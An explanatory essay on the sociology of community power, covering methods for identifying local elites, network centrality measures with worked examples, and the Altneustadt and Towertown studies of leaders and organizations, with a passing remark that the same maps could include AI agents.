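# Network studies of community elites and organizations, and whether they could locate influence among people and AI systems

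## How influence in a town was studied, and what a network map adds

Community power research is the study, in sociology and political science, of who makes a town's decisions, such as whether to tear down a slum, where to run a highway, and whom a party nominates for mayor. It became a separate field in the United States in the 1950s, and for about thirty years its researchers argued mostly about method. In the 1970s some sociologists began using social network analysis, which treats people or organizations as points and their dealings as lines between them, then measures each point's position in the network. They mapped the leaders of Altneustadt, a German town, and of Towertown in the American Midwest, and treated the people near the middle of the map as the influential ones. The points in such a map could also be AI agents that send one another messages.

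Much of this literature uses "power" and "influence" as synonyms. It often starts from the definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl published in 1957, which Baldwin still defends in *The Faces of Power Revisited*: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what B would have done if A had said nothing. Researchers therefore looked for outward signs and settled on three, which Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, nicknames "who stands out", "who sits" and "who wins".

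### Asking, listing and tracing

Floyd Hunter, a social worker turned sociologist, studied power in Atlanta with the reputational method, which means asking people who they think matters most. For *Community Power Structure*, first published in 1953, he collected lists of business, government, civic and "society" leaders, 175 names in all. According to Domhoff's *Atlanta*, a panel of 14 well-informed professionals picked the top leaders from the lists, and Hunter kept the 40 with the most votes and was able to interview 27 of them. He asked each who mattered most in the city, and he added five people whom the interviewees kept naming and the panel had missed. He found that a fairly small set of businessmen and corporate lawyers worked out new policies over lunch and in private clubs, well before the public heard of them.

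Critics of the reputational method replied that it measures opinion. Rice (1982), in *Who Rules in Local Communities*, collects their objections: nobody knows in advance how many "top leaders" a town has, the judges may each have a different standard of "top", and a single ranking hides the possibility that one person is influential in housing and another in schools. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. A majority of Hunter's leaders called the chairman of Coca-Cola the most important man in Atlanta, yet 21 of the 27 would have put the chairman of Georgia Power & Light in charge of a new policy committee. Domhoff, a firm defender of Hunter, explains that the Coca-Cola chairman was busy with national politics and left most local business to his vice-presidents and lawyers. When the political scientist Kent Jennings later studied Atlanta again, however, he concluded that most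 of the people reputed to be influential had used their influence in at least one area of policy.

Researchers using the positional method list important offices and record who holds them, so they don't have to rely on gossip. C. Wright Mills based *The Power Elite* (1956), his account of who ran the United States, largely on this method. In the German elite study of 1995, according to Hoffmann-Lange's *Methods of Elite Identification* (2018), researchers listed 4,587 top positions in 14 sectors of society, found that 3,941 people held them, and interviewed 2,341 of those people. Because the method needs only records, other researchers can repeat such a study, and historians can use it to study people who have died. But the method can't weight the offices, so a head of department who never uses their authority counts as much as one who uses it daily. It also leaves out people who have excellent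 connections but no title.

To observe influence in use, Dahl followed decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). He credited people with direct influence when they successfully initiated a proposal or vetoed one. By Hoffmann-Lange's summary, he identified 50 top leaders, of whom 27 had affected only one decision and three had succeeded in more than one area of policy. No single group seemed to run the city. Dahl also pointed out that none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for the study had even hinted at a secret cabal.

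Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made the standard objection to this decisional method in 1962. If somebody is strong enough to keep an issue off the agenda, there is no decision to trace, so the strongest person in town may not appear in the record. Officials may also drop a plan because they can guess who would fight it. Hoffmann-Lange adds that the method can make the opposite error and credit a delegate who was only carrying out someone else's wishes. Baldwin thinks the critics were unfair to Dahl because they attacked one measure of influence, while his book used six and discussed suppressed issues at some length. This defends Dahl more than it defends counting vetoes and initiatives, which still misses the influence of unspoken threats.

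In this debate, one could usually predict the finding from the method. Sociologists tended to ask about reputations and find a small elite, while political scientists tended to trace decisions and find many competing groups. Rice quotes Robert Presthus's remark that the sociologists had found monopoly and the political scientists oligopoly, and that the political scientists had picked the nicer word. There were exceptions. L. Vaughn Blankenship used both methods in two small towns in New York State and got largely the same people.

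### The relations among leaders

Each of these methods produces a list of names, perhaps with scores. Two towns could have identical lists of ten leaders even if the leaders in one have lunch together every week and those in the other form two camps of five that have not spoken since the last election. The towns would govern themselves very differently, but the lists would not show the difference. Raymond Wolfinger, another of Hunter's critics, made nearly the same complaint when he said that a ranking of leaders does not establish whether they are allies or enemies.

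Hunter and Dahl both paid some attention to ties among leaders. Hunter asked his leaders how well they knew one another, and he described overlapping "crowds", such as a banking crowd and a utility crowd, rather than one pyramid. Dahl came closer to a network analysis. One pattern of leadership he considered for New Haven was a "coalition of chieftains", near-equals who bargain with each other, and *Who Governs?* allows that any hierarchy among them might rest almost entirely on who holds a central position in the network of communications. But finding that position requires a record of who communicates with whom, which a tally of successful proposals does not contain.

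Network researchers made relations their main data. According to the publisher's description of Knoke's *Political Networks*, the approach begins from the assumption that relationships of influence and domination are the most important elements of political power. Researchers still used the older methods to decide whose names go on the map, which is called setting the boundary. They usually do this by looking at reputations, offices and past decisions, and Knoke (1993), in *Networks of Elite Structure and Decision Making*, describes researchers combining all three.

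### Reading a map

A node in the network is a person, an organization or, in principle, an AI system. A tie is a relation of one stated kind between two nodes, such as "discusses town affairs with" or "gives money to". Researchers have to state the kind because a map of conversations among twenty people can look very different from a map of payments among them.

Some ties have a direction. If a shopkeeper names the mayor as a leader, the mayor may not name the shopkeeper. De Grazia, in *Discovering National Elites*, a manual for finding a country's leaders, describes drawing such choices as lines, which converge from lesser leaders on a few top influentials. When ties are directed, researchers must count those a node receives separately from those it sends, since ten people asking you for advice is different from you asking ten people. Researchers usually treat conversation as having no direction.

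Path distance is the smallest number of ties needed to get from one node to another. Neighbours are at distance 1, a neighbour's neighbour at distance 2, and so on.

Centrality is harder, because by the 1970s researchers had proposed many measures of it, some nearly unintelligible. The sociologist Linton Freeman clarified the concept in *Centrality in Social Networks* (1978). He noticed that everyone agreed the middle of a star is central. The person there talks to all the others, and they talk only to that person. Freeman asked what was special about this position and found three separate properties.

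The node at the center of the star has the most ties. A node's number of ties is called its degree, and Freeman treats it as a sign of potential communication activity.

The middle node is also nearest to all the others. Closeness is based on the sum of a node's path distances to every other node, with a lower sum meaning a more central node. Dividing the number of other nodes by that sum allows comparison between networks of different sizes, and gives 1 for a node directly connected to all the others. Freeman argues that closeness matters because news from a close node spreads quickly, and because such a node needs few go-betweens and so depends less on other people. The measure breaks down if any node is unreachable, because the distance to it is infinite.

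And the middle lies on the way between the others. Betweenness counts how often a node sits on the shortest paths linking other pairs. A person placed there can hold back a message or distort it, so Freeman treats betweenness as potential for control. Where a pair has several equally short paths, he gives a node credit for the fraction of them that pass through it. If $g_{ij}$ is the number of shortest paths between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $g_{ij}(k)$ the number of those that run through $k$, then

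$$C_B(k)=\sum_{i<j}\frac{g_{ij}(k)}{g_{ij}}$$

with the sum taken over all pairs that do not include $k$.

The differences show up in a row of five people, F1–E1–D–E2–F2, who can each talk only to immediate neighbours (experimenters have put real people in this arrangement). D's distances to the others are 1, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 6. E1 is one step from F1, one from D, two from E2 and three from F2, for a total of 7. F1's distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. D scores 4 for betweenness because it is on the only route between F1 and E2, F1 and F2, E1 and E2, and E1 and F2. E1 scores 3 because it is on the only route from F1 to D, to E2 and to F2. F1 and F2 score 0 because they are not on the route between any other two people.

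| Person | Degree | Summed distance to the others | Relative closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 6 | 0.67 | 4 |
| E1, E2 | 2 | 7 | 0.57 | 3 |
| F1, F2 | 1 | 10 | 0.40 | 0 |

D is the most central person on closeness and betweenness, but ties with the two Es on degree. Whether D is the most central therefore depends on the measure, and anyone who makes that claim has to name it. This problem doesn't arise in a five-person star, where the person in the middle has the best possible score on all three measures, with a degree of 4, a summed distance of 4 and a betweenness of 6.

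A single extra tie can also erase D's lead. Suppose F1 and F2, at the two ends of the chain, turn out to be old friends who talk every week. Their tie closes the chain into a ring, in which all five people have degree 2, summed distance 6 and betweenness 1. D's betweenness falls from 4 to 1, even though D has the same two neighbours and the same distances to everyone. A researcher who failed to record the friendship would still report D as the most central of the five.

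### From position to influence

Researchers who studied towns inferred influence from a central position, an idea that predates their work. The psychologist Alex Bavelas proposed in 1948 that the two go together in small groups. Freeman reports that the first experiments supported this proposal, but that twenty years of further experiments gave confusing and often contradictory results. Part of the difficulty is that "D is influential" can mean at least three things.

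It can mean that others reach D easily. We can calculate this from the map, provided that the ties are right and that people use the short routes. D hears from both ends of the row sooner than anyone else does. That is an advantage, but Freeman was careful to write of *potential* for control, which D may not use.

D's centrality can mean that others think D influential. People with a reputation attract callers, so the centrality may be an effect of the reputation and not evidence of where the reputation came from. Centrality and reputation also don't always coincide. De Grazia warns about the powerful man's poker friends and handymen, who turn up in elite circles and may have no power, though they can be useful for passing on messages. A map of conversations could easily place such a person near the centre. Franz Urban Pappi compared centrality in the communication network with reputation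 for power in a medium-sized West German city and, according to Hoffmann-Lange, found a correlation of 0.43. More central people therefore tended to have stronger reputations, but centrality accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in reputation.

It can also mean that D gets D's way, which is what Dahl's definition requires. D might relay every message faithfully and still lose every argument. D may not even be the person to fear. F1 can reach others only through E1, so E1, who ranks second on the map, can block F1's requests by refusing to pass them along. A record of who talks to whom does not include what any of them wanted, so finding out whether D prevails requires learning what D wanted and then checking what the town did.

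## Interviews with town leaders in Altneustadt and Towertown

In the early 1970s the American sociologist Edward Laumann and the German sociologist Franz Urban Pappi tried to locate influence in this way among the leaders of a real town. Pappi had won a grant for a community study in the spring of 1970 and planned to look Laumann up during a summer course in Michigan. When he arrived, he learned that Laumann had left for a sabbatical in Cologne, at the archive where Pappi worked. Pappi (2015) recalls in *Themenschwerpunkte einer Wissenschaftlerlaufbahn*, an essay on his own career, that the grant application had not mentioned a survey of the elite. The two men added one to find out whether network analysis could describe a town's power structure and explain the outcomes of its collective decisions.

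### The towns

Altneustadt, roughly "old new town", is a pseudonym for Jülich, a small town in North Rhine-Westphalia with a nuclear research facility. The real name appears in the archive's catalogue entry for the elite survey, Pappi (1971), *Gemeindestudie Jülich (Elite)*. A companion survey, Pappi (1971), *Gemeindestudie Jülich (Wissenschaftler)*, covered 650 of the facility's scientific staff.

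In *Community-Elite Influence Structures*, Laumann, Marsden and Galaskiewicz (1977) extended the approach to Towertown, also a pseudonym. Andrews and Herzberg (1985), in *Interorganizational Resource Links in Towertown, U.S.A*, describe it as a midwestern community of 32,000 people, 60 miles from a large metropolitan centre, with a state university of almost 24,000 students.

In *Networks of Collective Action*, their book on Altneustadt, Laumann and Pappi (1976) ask whether the town might reveal principles that hold for other towns, as fruit flies do for other species in genetics. They compared it systematically with other German cities. But Altneustadt and Towertown each had a large scientific or academic institution, unlike most towns of their size, so some of what they have in common may come from that.

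### Choosing the leaders

Laumann and Pappi combined the positional and reputational methods to choose whom to interview. The catalogue entry dates the survey to spring 1971 and gives the number 46, evidently the number of leaders interviewed.

*Die Netzwerkanalyse als Methode zur Untersuchung der Struktur kommunaler Eliten* (Pappi 1981), a short paper on how to study municipal elites, explains the reasoning behind such a selection. The researcher divides the town's life into institutional sectors, then lists the main organizations in each and the people who run them. At a minimum, Pappi includes the party groups on the town council, the town administration, business, culture (meaning schools and churches), and clubs and associations. He calls the council and the administration the "integrative core" because running the town is their whole job. A factory director, by contrast, has a firm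 to run and may care about town affairs only when they affect the local economy.

In Pappi's view, an organization with its head office in the town belongs to the local system, whatever it does. An outside authority is harder to place, since it may be able to give orders to a local office. Pappi's test is whether the authority decides for all towns of a certain kind or for this one in particular. The researcher leaves a ministry off the list if it changes the rules for every school in the state, but can't exclude it in advance if it decides whether this town gets a new school.

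The list of office-holders may include people whom nobody in local politics thinks about. Pappi therefore has the researcher ask the office-holders which of them are generally influential. He treats their answers as replies to "whom do you have to reckon with?" and counts the people named as members of the elite. This rule works for drawing the boundary, but it means that reputation helps decide who appears on the map, which the researchers later compare with reputation.

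### Asking about contacts

Interviewers visited the leaders with a standardized questionnaire about their contacts with influential people and groups, their influence on local events, their memberships and offices, the hours they spent on town affairs, and the coalitions they saw in the town's leadership. The leaders also gave their opinions on four issues (municipal reorganization, a non-denominational "community school", attracting industry, and public investment) and guessed the opinions of other people and groups on them.

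The researchers distinguished three kinds of contact: business or professional dealings, social meetings, and discussion of community affairs. Each kind forms a separate network, because a banker may do business with half the elite but see only two old friends socially.

The researcher then makes a table for each network, showing the path distance between every pair of leaders. With 46 leaders there are 1,035 pairs. Pappi recalls that he and Laumann wanted networks that were complete and clearly bounded, because the distances would mean little otherwise. If two leaders both talk to a third whom the researcher left out, they may appear to be four steps apart when they are really two.

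### Drawing the map

Smallest space analysis turns the 1,035 path distances into a picture, which makes patterns easier to see. The computer places each leader as a point on the page and moves the points until pairs with a short path distance lie close together and pairs with a long one lie far apart. It matches only the order of the distances, as closely as possible, so a pair three steps apart should lie farther apart than a pair two steps apart, but not necessarily one and a half times as far.

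Often no arrangement on a flat page puts all the distances in the right order, especially when a leader has many contacts who don't talk to each other. If there are five such contacts, the computer can put the leader in the middle and the contacts at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are then 1.18 times as far from each other as from the middle. That order is correct, because the contacts are two steps from each other and one step from the leader. With six contacts the corners form a hexagon, and neighbouring corners are exactly as far from each other as from the middle. With seven, the ratio falls to 0.87, so neighbouring contacts appear closer to each other than to the leader, even though they talk only to the leader.

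The usual measure of the error is the coefficient of alienation. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance on the page between leaders $i$ and $j$, and let $d^*_{ij}$ be those same page distances, reassigned among the pairs so that their order agrees with the order of the path distances. Then

$$K=\sqrt{1-\mu^2},\qquad \mu=\frac{\sum d_{ij}\,d^*_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum d_{ij}^2\;\sum {d^*_{ij}}^2}}$$

with each sum running over all pairs. $K$ is 0 when the order is perfect and rises as the picture gets worse. A low $K$ only means that the picture fits the table. It can't reveal whether the leaders reported their contacts correctly.

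Path distances are also coarse. In an elite of this size they usually take only a handful of values, so hundreds of pairs share the same distance, and the computer can draw one of these pairs slightly closer together than another even though the data show no difference. Small gaps between points therefore have little meaning. The map's compass directions have none, because rotating or flipping the map leaves every distance unchanged.

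### Reading the middle and the sectors

Laumann and Pappi expected the leaders near the middle of the map to be the most influential, because those leaders coordinate everyone else. They called this principle integrative centrality. The school head, the priest and the factory director each know their own part of town. Someone has to combine their demands into one budget, and that person needs short paths to all of them.

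If sectors shape people's contacts, leaders from the same sector should also lie in the same region of the map, with schools on one side, for example, and business on another. Under this principle, the middle can differ among the three networks. The council and the administration, Pappi's integrative core, should be in the middle of the community-affairs map. Bankers might well be in the middle of a business map, but their position there would be weaker evidence of influence over schools.

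Pappi's correlation of 0.43 in a West German city suggests that position and reputation match only loosely. A town with two hostile parties is a harder case for the principle. Suppose A and B lead the parties, and each has four followers who talk only to their own leader. A and B don't speak to each other, but both talk to G, a friendly notary who talks to no one else. G belongs in the exact middle of the map because the network is symmetrical.

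| Person | Degree | Summed distance to the others | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 19 | 30 |
| G | 2 | 18 | 25 |
| Each follower | 1 | 28 | 0 |

G is the closest to everyone, though only by one step, and so ranks as the most influential person in town on integrative centrality. G may really be the most influential, if A and B can settle nothing without G, or may only carry messages between A and B, who make all the decisions. A and B score higher on degree and betweenness, so they would rank as the most influential on either of those measures.

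### The rival camps in Altneustadt

In Altneustadt, Laumann and Pappi distinguish a dominant clique around the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the main centre-right party, from a rival clique around the Social Democrats (SPD). They analysed these coalitions through the leaders' informal relations, keeping the direction of each choice, and simplified the result using condensation, an operation from graph theory.

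Condensation merges people into a single point when each of them can reach all the others by following the arrows. For example, if X names Y, Y names Z and Z names X, the researcher merges all three. Arrows between any two merged points can run in only one direction, because if they ran both ways, the two sets would already have been merged into one. The result is a small diagram of groups, some of which choose others without being chosen back. Laumann and Pappi then compared the values and political strategies of the two party cliques' members, both within each coalition and between them.

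The cliques make the middle of the map harder to interpret. Pappi later distinguished two views of local power. In the institutional view, the big gap in power is between the centre, meaning the council and administration, and outlying sectors such as business and the churches. In the political view, the gap is between coalitions, and the researcher must then find out how far ahead the stronger coalition is and who holds power within it. An SPD group leader on a CDU-controlled council belongs to the centre in the institutional view but also to the weaker coalition, and so could be two steps from every influential person in Altneustadt and still be outvoted regularly.

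Pappi thought sectors were a better unit than individuals for comparing towns, because a statement about how business relates to the council can apply to both Altneustadt and Towertown, unlike one about a particular mayor. But he warned that the members of a sector might not act together. If a lasting coalition splits the sector, the average position of its members matches no member's actual position. He expected this most often in politics, because parties are lasting coalitions by definition.

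### A causal model

Because a map can't explain why the leaders are placed where they are on it, Laumann, Verbrugge and Pappi (1974), in *A causal modelling approach to the study of a community elite's influence*, looked for the causes of the Altneustadt elite's influence structure. In a causal model, the researcher first decides which variables come earlier and which later, then estimates how strongly each affects those after it.

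The estimates depend on the assumed causal order, which interviews from a single spring can't establish. Suppose, with invented figures, that doing business together correlates at 0.5 with meeting socially, and meeting socially at 0.6 with discussing town affairs. If doing business together leads to meeting socially, and meeting socially leads to discussing town affairs, the correlation between the first and the last should be 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. A finding of 0.30 would fit this order, but it would fit equally well if the order were reversed, or if meeting socially led to both of the others. The researcher needs outside knowledge to choose among these explanations, for example that two leaders were in business together for ten years before either entered politics.

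A second problem with using pairs as the unit in models of ties is that the pairs are not independent. The 1,035 pairs in Altneustadt come from only 46 people. Each person appears in 45 pairs, so one unusually sociable leader affects all 45. Ordinary significance tests assume independence, so they would make the estimates look much more certain than they are.

### Leaders with similar ties

Path distance captures one aspect of a network. White, Boorman and Breiger (1976), in *Social Structure from Multiple Networks. I*, noted that one line of earlier research had concentrated on the paths, or "threads", through a single network. Their own method, blockmodelling, groups two people together when they have the same kinds of ties to the same others, even if the two don't know each other.

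Consider the local chairmen of the CDU and the SPD. Suppose both deal with the town clerk, the newspaper editor and the savings bank, and they refuse to deal with each other. On a path-distance map they are two steps apart, like any number of other pairs. In a blockmodel they occupy the same position, and either could replace the other without changing the pattern. A simple way to measure the similarity of two leaders is

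$$s_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{q\neq i,j}\left[(x^k_{iq}-x^k_{jq})^2+(x^k_{qi}-x^k_{qj})^2\right]}$$

where $x^k_{iq}$ is 1 if $i$ reports a tie of kind $k$ to $q$, and 0 otherwise. The two chairmen score 0, a perfect match, provided that others also treat them alike. The sum runs over all kinds of tie at once, so business, social and political contacts enter into a single comparison. A map of one network, by contrast, shows nothing about the other two.

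In the invented town above, A's four followers match one another exactly, even though they never talk to each other. A and B do the same job but do not match, because they do it for different people and the measure compares ties to particular people.

Two doctoral students, Ronald Burt at Chicago and Ronald Breiger, a student of Harrison White at Harvard, tested their methods on the Altneustadt data. Burt (1977), in *Positions in Multiple Network Systems, Part Two*, treated the elite as a set of ranked statuses and looked for the pattern of relations that defined each one, which he called its role-set. He asked what kinds of relation distinguished the role-sets and how a leader's resources were related to prestige. A path-distance map isn't suited to these questions. If the researcher drops the direction of the ties, a leader whom many people seek out might sit as far from the middle as one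 who seeks out many people, and the map can't distinguish them. Burt's approach treats them as holding different statuses.

### Do the two towns share a structure?

Breiger and Pattison (1978), in *The Joint Role Structure of Two Communities' Elites*, used blockmodels to compare the towns. They compared the rules by which different kinds of tie combine, because they could not simply lay one town's map over the other's. The maps show different people, and their orientation is arbitrary.

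Two ties can be combined into a compound tie, such as "friend's business contact." In some towns, a leader's friends do business with the same people the leader does, so "friend's business contact" and "business contact" pick out the same groups. In others, friends link the leader to people the leader doesn't do business with, and the two relations differ. After grouping the leaders into blocks, the researcher can work out all such compounds and record which of them coincide. The resulting table is the town's role structure. It contains no names, so a researcher can compare it with the table for a town on another continent.

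Breiger and Pattison isolated the features that the two elites shared and interpreted them through Mark Granovetter's argument about the strength of weak ties. Granovetter pointed out in 1973 that close friends tend to have the same friends, so news from outside one's circle usually arrives through acquaintances. The argument translates easily into rules for compound ties. Two strong ties in a row make a strong tie, and any chain that contains a weak tie is weak. If both towns followed these rules, with the same kinds of contact serving as strong and weak ties, their elites would be alike in a way that no drawing of points could have shown.

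McConaghy (1981) argued that Breiger and Pattison had defined "shared" incorrectly. They had used the joint homomorphic reduction, a technique from Boorman and White's *Social Structure from Multiple Networks. II. Role Structures* (1976), which merges two compound ties whenever they coincide in either town. If a friend's business contacts are the leader's own business contacts in Altneustadt but not in Towertown, the reduction still treats the two relations as one, so its table contains an equation that is false in Towertown. McConaghy kept only the equations that hold in both towns, and found that the two elites did not share the relative strength of ties and were very different.

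Pattison (1981), in *A Reply to McConaghy*, traced the disagreement to whether one describes a role structure by the simpler structures it can be reduced to or by the equations that define it. She preferred the reductions, mainly because, she argued, a researcher can trace them back to relations in the original blockmodel. That helps anyone who wants to know what the algebra means in terms of groups of leaders. But McConaghy's definition is closer to what most people mean when they say that two towns have something in common, since a rule that fails in one of the towns isn't common to both. McConaghy's result also counts against using Altneustadt as a model for studying towns in general, because the same questions and method produced role structures with little in common when applied to the leaders of two small towns.

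### When talk produces reputation

The maps and the blockmodels both rely on what leaders told interviewers about their contacts. If leaders name people as influential because they know them, reputed influence also largely reflects those contacts, and the match between position and reputation would be circular.

The effect can be large. Suppose everyone in the town of A, B and G answers the question "who is influential?" by naming exactly the people they talk to. A and B receive five nominations each, G two, and each follower one, so every person's reputation equals their degree. Summed distance isn't a count of contacts, but it still correlates with reputation at −0.85, meaning that people closer to everyone else tend to have better reputations. This correlation is about twice as strong as the one in Pappi's West German city, even though the example doesn't assume that anyone influences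 anyone else.

This doesn't show that the real correlation was an artefact. Busy leaders may seek out influential people, in which case influence leads to contact and the informants are right. A researcher could count only nominations from people who have no contact with the person they name, though this would leave none in the invented town. The nominations left in a real town would be more convincing, but the researcher would lose the testimony of the people who know the leader best.

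Pappi's 1981 paper contains an equation that can help with part of the problem. He wanted to explain how often members of sector $i$ name members of sector $j$ as powerful. With $m_{ij}$ for the number of namings and $\bar m_{ij}$ for the number of times they could have named someone and did not, he writes

$$\log\frac{m_{ij}}{\bar m_{ij}}=\theta+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_{ij}$$

$\theta$ measures how common nominations are overall, $\alpha_i$ how readily sector $i$ makes them, and $\beta_j$ how often sector $j$ receives them from all sectors. $\gamma_{ij}$ captures whatever is specific to the pair. Suppose council members have 3 to 1 odds of naming a fellow member and 1 to 3 odds of naming a business leader, while business leaders name both groups at even odds. Council members' odds of naming their own group are then nine times their odds of naming business leaders, while business leaders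 show no preference. General popularity would affect both groups of informants alike, so this difference must appear in $\gamma_{ij}$. A large value for nominations within a sector suggests that people may be naming their own circle, but it doesn't prove it, since council members might know better who runs the council.

Selection distorts the comparison in the other direction. Laumann and Pappi had used reputation to choose the leaders, so people with no reputation were mostly missing from the map. Comparing only the well known with the very well known usually makes a correlation smaller than it would be across the whole town. Without more data, nobody can say which error was larger.

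Pappi's remedy was to measure the power structure separately from particular decisions, and then see whether the structure predicts the decisions. Otherwise, he wrote, a study might end with some people belonging to the elite and others making the decisions. He therefore didn't measure the structure by asking who had influenced whom on a given issue, since the answers would already contain the outcome that the structure was supposed to explain. A general question about reputation avoids that overlap, but it still relies on the leaders' opinions of one another. A firmer check has to use something they did not report about themselves, such as which side won the town's disputes.

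## Surveys of money, information and support among organizations

Researchers can rely less on leaders' opinions of one another if they ask about the organizations those leaders run. Organizations keep records of payments to each other, but not of friendships between their leaders. If a bank gives a hospital $20,000 towards a new ward, for example, both enter the payment in their accounts, and an interviewer can ask each of them about it.

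Organizations also hold most of what people in a town want from each other. A bank president can approve loans only while he has the job, and when he retires, his successor takes over the loans, the seat on the hospital's board and probably the informal contacts. *Community Structure as Interorganizational Linkages* (Laumann, Galaskiewicz and Marsden, 1978) reviews research that treats a community's structure as the links among its organizations. A map of these links stays roughly valid after an election or a death, whereas a map of 46 individuals may become outdated.

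People usually know whom they talk to, but a person who answers a questionnaire for a whole organization may not know about all its contacts. A hospital has hundreds of employees, for example, and its director may not know that the head nurse calls the welfare office every morning.

Theory also lagged behind the data. The leading idea, resource dependence, is that an organization has to accommodate whoever controls the money or goods it can't do without. *Resources, Homophily, and Dependence*, a study of ties among human service agencies, cites the 1978 review to support the complaint that this perspective had produced few directly testable propositions. Fifteen years after that review, Mizruchi and Galaskiewicz (1993) still counted resource dependence as only one of three traditions in network research on organizations, along with a social class framework and an institutional model. All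 three could explain the bank's gift to the hospital. The hospital may need the money, the bank president and the hospital's trustees may come from the same few families, or banks may give to hospitals because respectable banks do. The line on the map is the same in each case, but the bank has much influence over the hospital only if the first explanation is right.

### The organizations of Towertown

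Sociologists from the University of Chicago identified 109 formal organizations in Towertown. According to Andrews and Herzberg, these included every manufacturer with more than 20 employees, as well as banks, law firms, business associations, service clubs, labour unions, city departments, political organizations, news media, churches, and health, welfare and educational institutions. The sociologists chose organizations by type and size, whereas reputation had helped decide the list in Altneustadt. The Towertown list would therefore include a church that nobody thought influential but leave out a machine shop with 15 workers, even if its owner was well connected.

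The network covers 73 of the 109 organizations, or about two thirds. Those 73 form 2,628 pairs, fewer than half of the 5,886 pairs among all 109.

The researchers recorded flows of money, information and moral support separately in each direction. Each pair of organizations therefore has six possible flows, and the whole network has 15,768.

Galaskiewicz (1979), in *Exchange networks and community politics*, a book based on his Chicago thesis, mapped the ties among organizations separately for each resource. He used the maps to measure how close any two organizations were and how central each one was, and he looked for the characteristics that went with being central. He also related an organization's position to its part in local issues and its reputation for influence. He concluded that an organization's characteristics affect the ties it has, and that its position among those ties affects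 what it does next.

Galaskiewicz found in the Towertown book that more central organizations were more likely to succeed politically, which is the book's most important result for locating influence. Critics often complained that network researchers described social structure without showing that it made any difference. Mizruchi, in *Social Network Analysis*, a review of the field, lists the book among a few early exceptions because of this finding. Winning a dispute is firmer evidence of influence than a reputation, but the finding is still only an association. An organization's wealth may both make it central in the money network and help it win disputes.

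Being central can also harm a participant. Mizruchi describes a study by Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner of a price-fixing conspiracy in the American electrical equipment industry, in which the central participants were the most likely to be found guilty. Presumably so many people had dealt with them that investigators could find them easily, through the same short paths that brought them news.

### What travels together, and what comes back

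Money, information and support can each flow in either direction between two organizations, so a researcher can ask whether one flow makes another more likely. Three patterns matter here, and a bank and a hospital can illustrate them.

| Pattern | Bank to hospital | Hospital to bank |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual | Information | Information |
| Multiplex | Money and support | Nothing |
| Exchange | Money | Information |

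In a mutual pattern, the same resource flows both ways between two organizations. In a multiplex pattern, two resources flow the same way, and in an exchange, one resource flows out while a different one comes back. Real pairs of organizations often combine these patterns. Money, information and support can each flow in either direction, which makes six possible flows and 64 combinations, or 36 if it doesn't matter which organization is which.

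Counting mutual pairs would be misleading, because a common resource will often flow both ways by chance. Suppose a researcher examines 100 pairs of organizations and labels the members of each pair X and Y. Information flows both ways in 12 pairs, only from X to Y in 8, only from Y to X in 8, and not at all in 72. The odds that Y informs X are 12 to 8 when X informs Y, and 8 to 72 when X does not. The first odds are 13.5 times the second, so information clearly tends to be reciprocated. Now suppose money flows both ways in 1 pair, only from X to Y in 9, only from Y to X in 9, and not at all in 81. The odds that Y pays X are 1 to 9 whether or not X pays Y, so the one mutual pair is what chance alone would produce.

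In *Interorganizational resource networks*, Galaskiewicz and Marsden (1978) found that in Towertown, information had the strongest tendency to be mutual and money the weakest. One would expect this, because a newspaper that tells the mayor's office about a strike still has the information and will probably want something in return, whereas if a bank gave a hospital $20,000 and got $20,000 back, neither would gain anything.

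Galaskiewicz and Marsden found multiplex patterns for all three pairs of resources. An organization that gave another money, for example, was also more likely to give it support. Organizations also tended to exchange money for information and support for information, but they found no such tendency for money and support.

In Towertown, the organizations that gave money also tended to give support, and recipients were not especially likely to support their donors in return. A cynic about local politics would have predicted the opposite, that organizations buy support with donations. These results don't rule out influence through money. A hospital that depends on the bank may never support it publicly but still avoid opposing it, and a survey of support would not record that.

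Organizations that informed each other were also more likely to support each other, and vice versa. Information was part of every exchange pattern Galaskiewicz and Marsden found and, taken by itself, had the strongest tendency to be mutual. They therefore suggested that information flows may be a precondition for more elaborate relations, with organizations talking first and only later lending each other money or their good name.

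The suggestion is plausible, but other sequences would produce the same pattern. After the bank pays for the ward, the hospital will send it a report on the construction, so a survey taken that year will show money going one way and information going the other, even though the money came first. Information is also the easiest of the three to give, so it may appear alongside money and support because it appears almost everywhere. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to survey the same organizations twice and check whether pairs that only exchanged information in the first survey had begun to give each other money or support by the second.

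A map of path distances doesn't show direction, so it suits information better than money. Information tends to flow both ways, so leaving out direction often loses little, but direction is the most important fact about a flow of money.

### Givers, receivers and go-betweens

Consider three invented organizations, each with money ties to five others.

| Organization | Gives money to | Receives money from | Degree |
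|---|---|---|---|
| Family foundation | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Homeless shelter | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Charity appeal | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A foundation that funds five organizations and a shelter that receives money from five donors are equally central by degree. But if the foundation closes, five organizations have to find money elsewhere, whereas the shelter's closure leaves its donors with money to spare. It hurts the shelter's residents, who are not included in the network.

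Galaskiewicz and Krohn (1984), in *Positions, Roles, and Dependencies in a Community Interorganization System*, separated these cases by looking for roles in the networks of money, information and moral support in two communities, Towertown and River City. In their terms, the foundation would be a generator of money, the shelter a consumer, and the appeal a transmitter, because it collects from some organizations and passes the money on to others. A role describes what an organization does with a resource, not which partners it has. Two foundations can both be generators without sharing a recipient, just as A and B did the same job for different followers in the invented town of two parties.

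Galaskiewicz and Krohn examined dependence in the money network at two levels. Local dependence concerns an organization's direct dealings with others, and global dependence concerns its position in the whole network. For example, the shelter may depend on the town's largest factory without having any tie to it, if the factory gives most of the money that the charity appeal distributes. They analysed the global dependencies with loglinear models, the same family of models as Pappi's equation for nominations between sectors.

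They then asked whether an organization's global position might explain its perceived influence in community affairs. The roles allow for competing predictions. If people defer to whoever has money, the generators should have the best reputations. But a transmitter such as the appeal decides which shelter gets the factory's donation, so transmitters might matter more to recipients. A foundation with its name on the library will probably rank high in perceived influence whether or not it has changed anyone's decisions.

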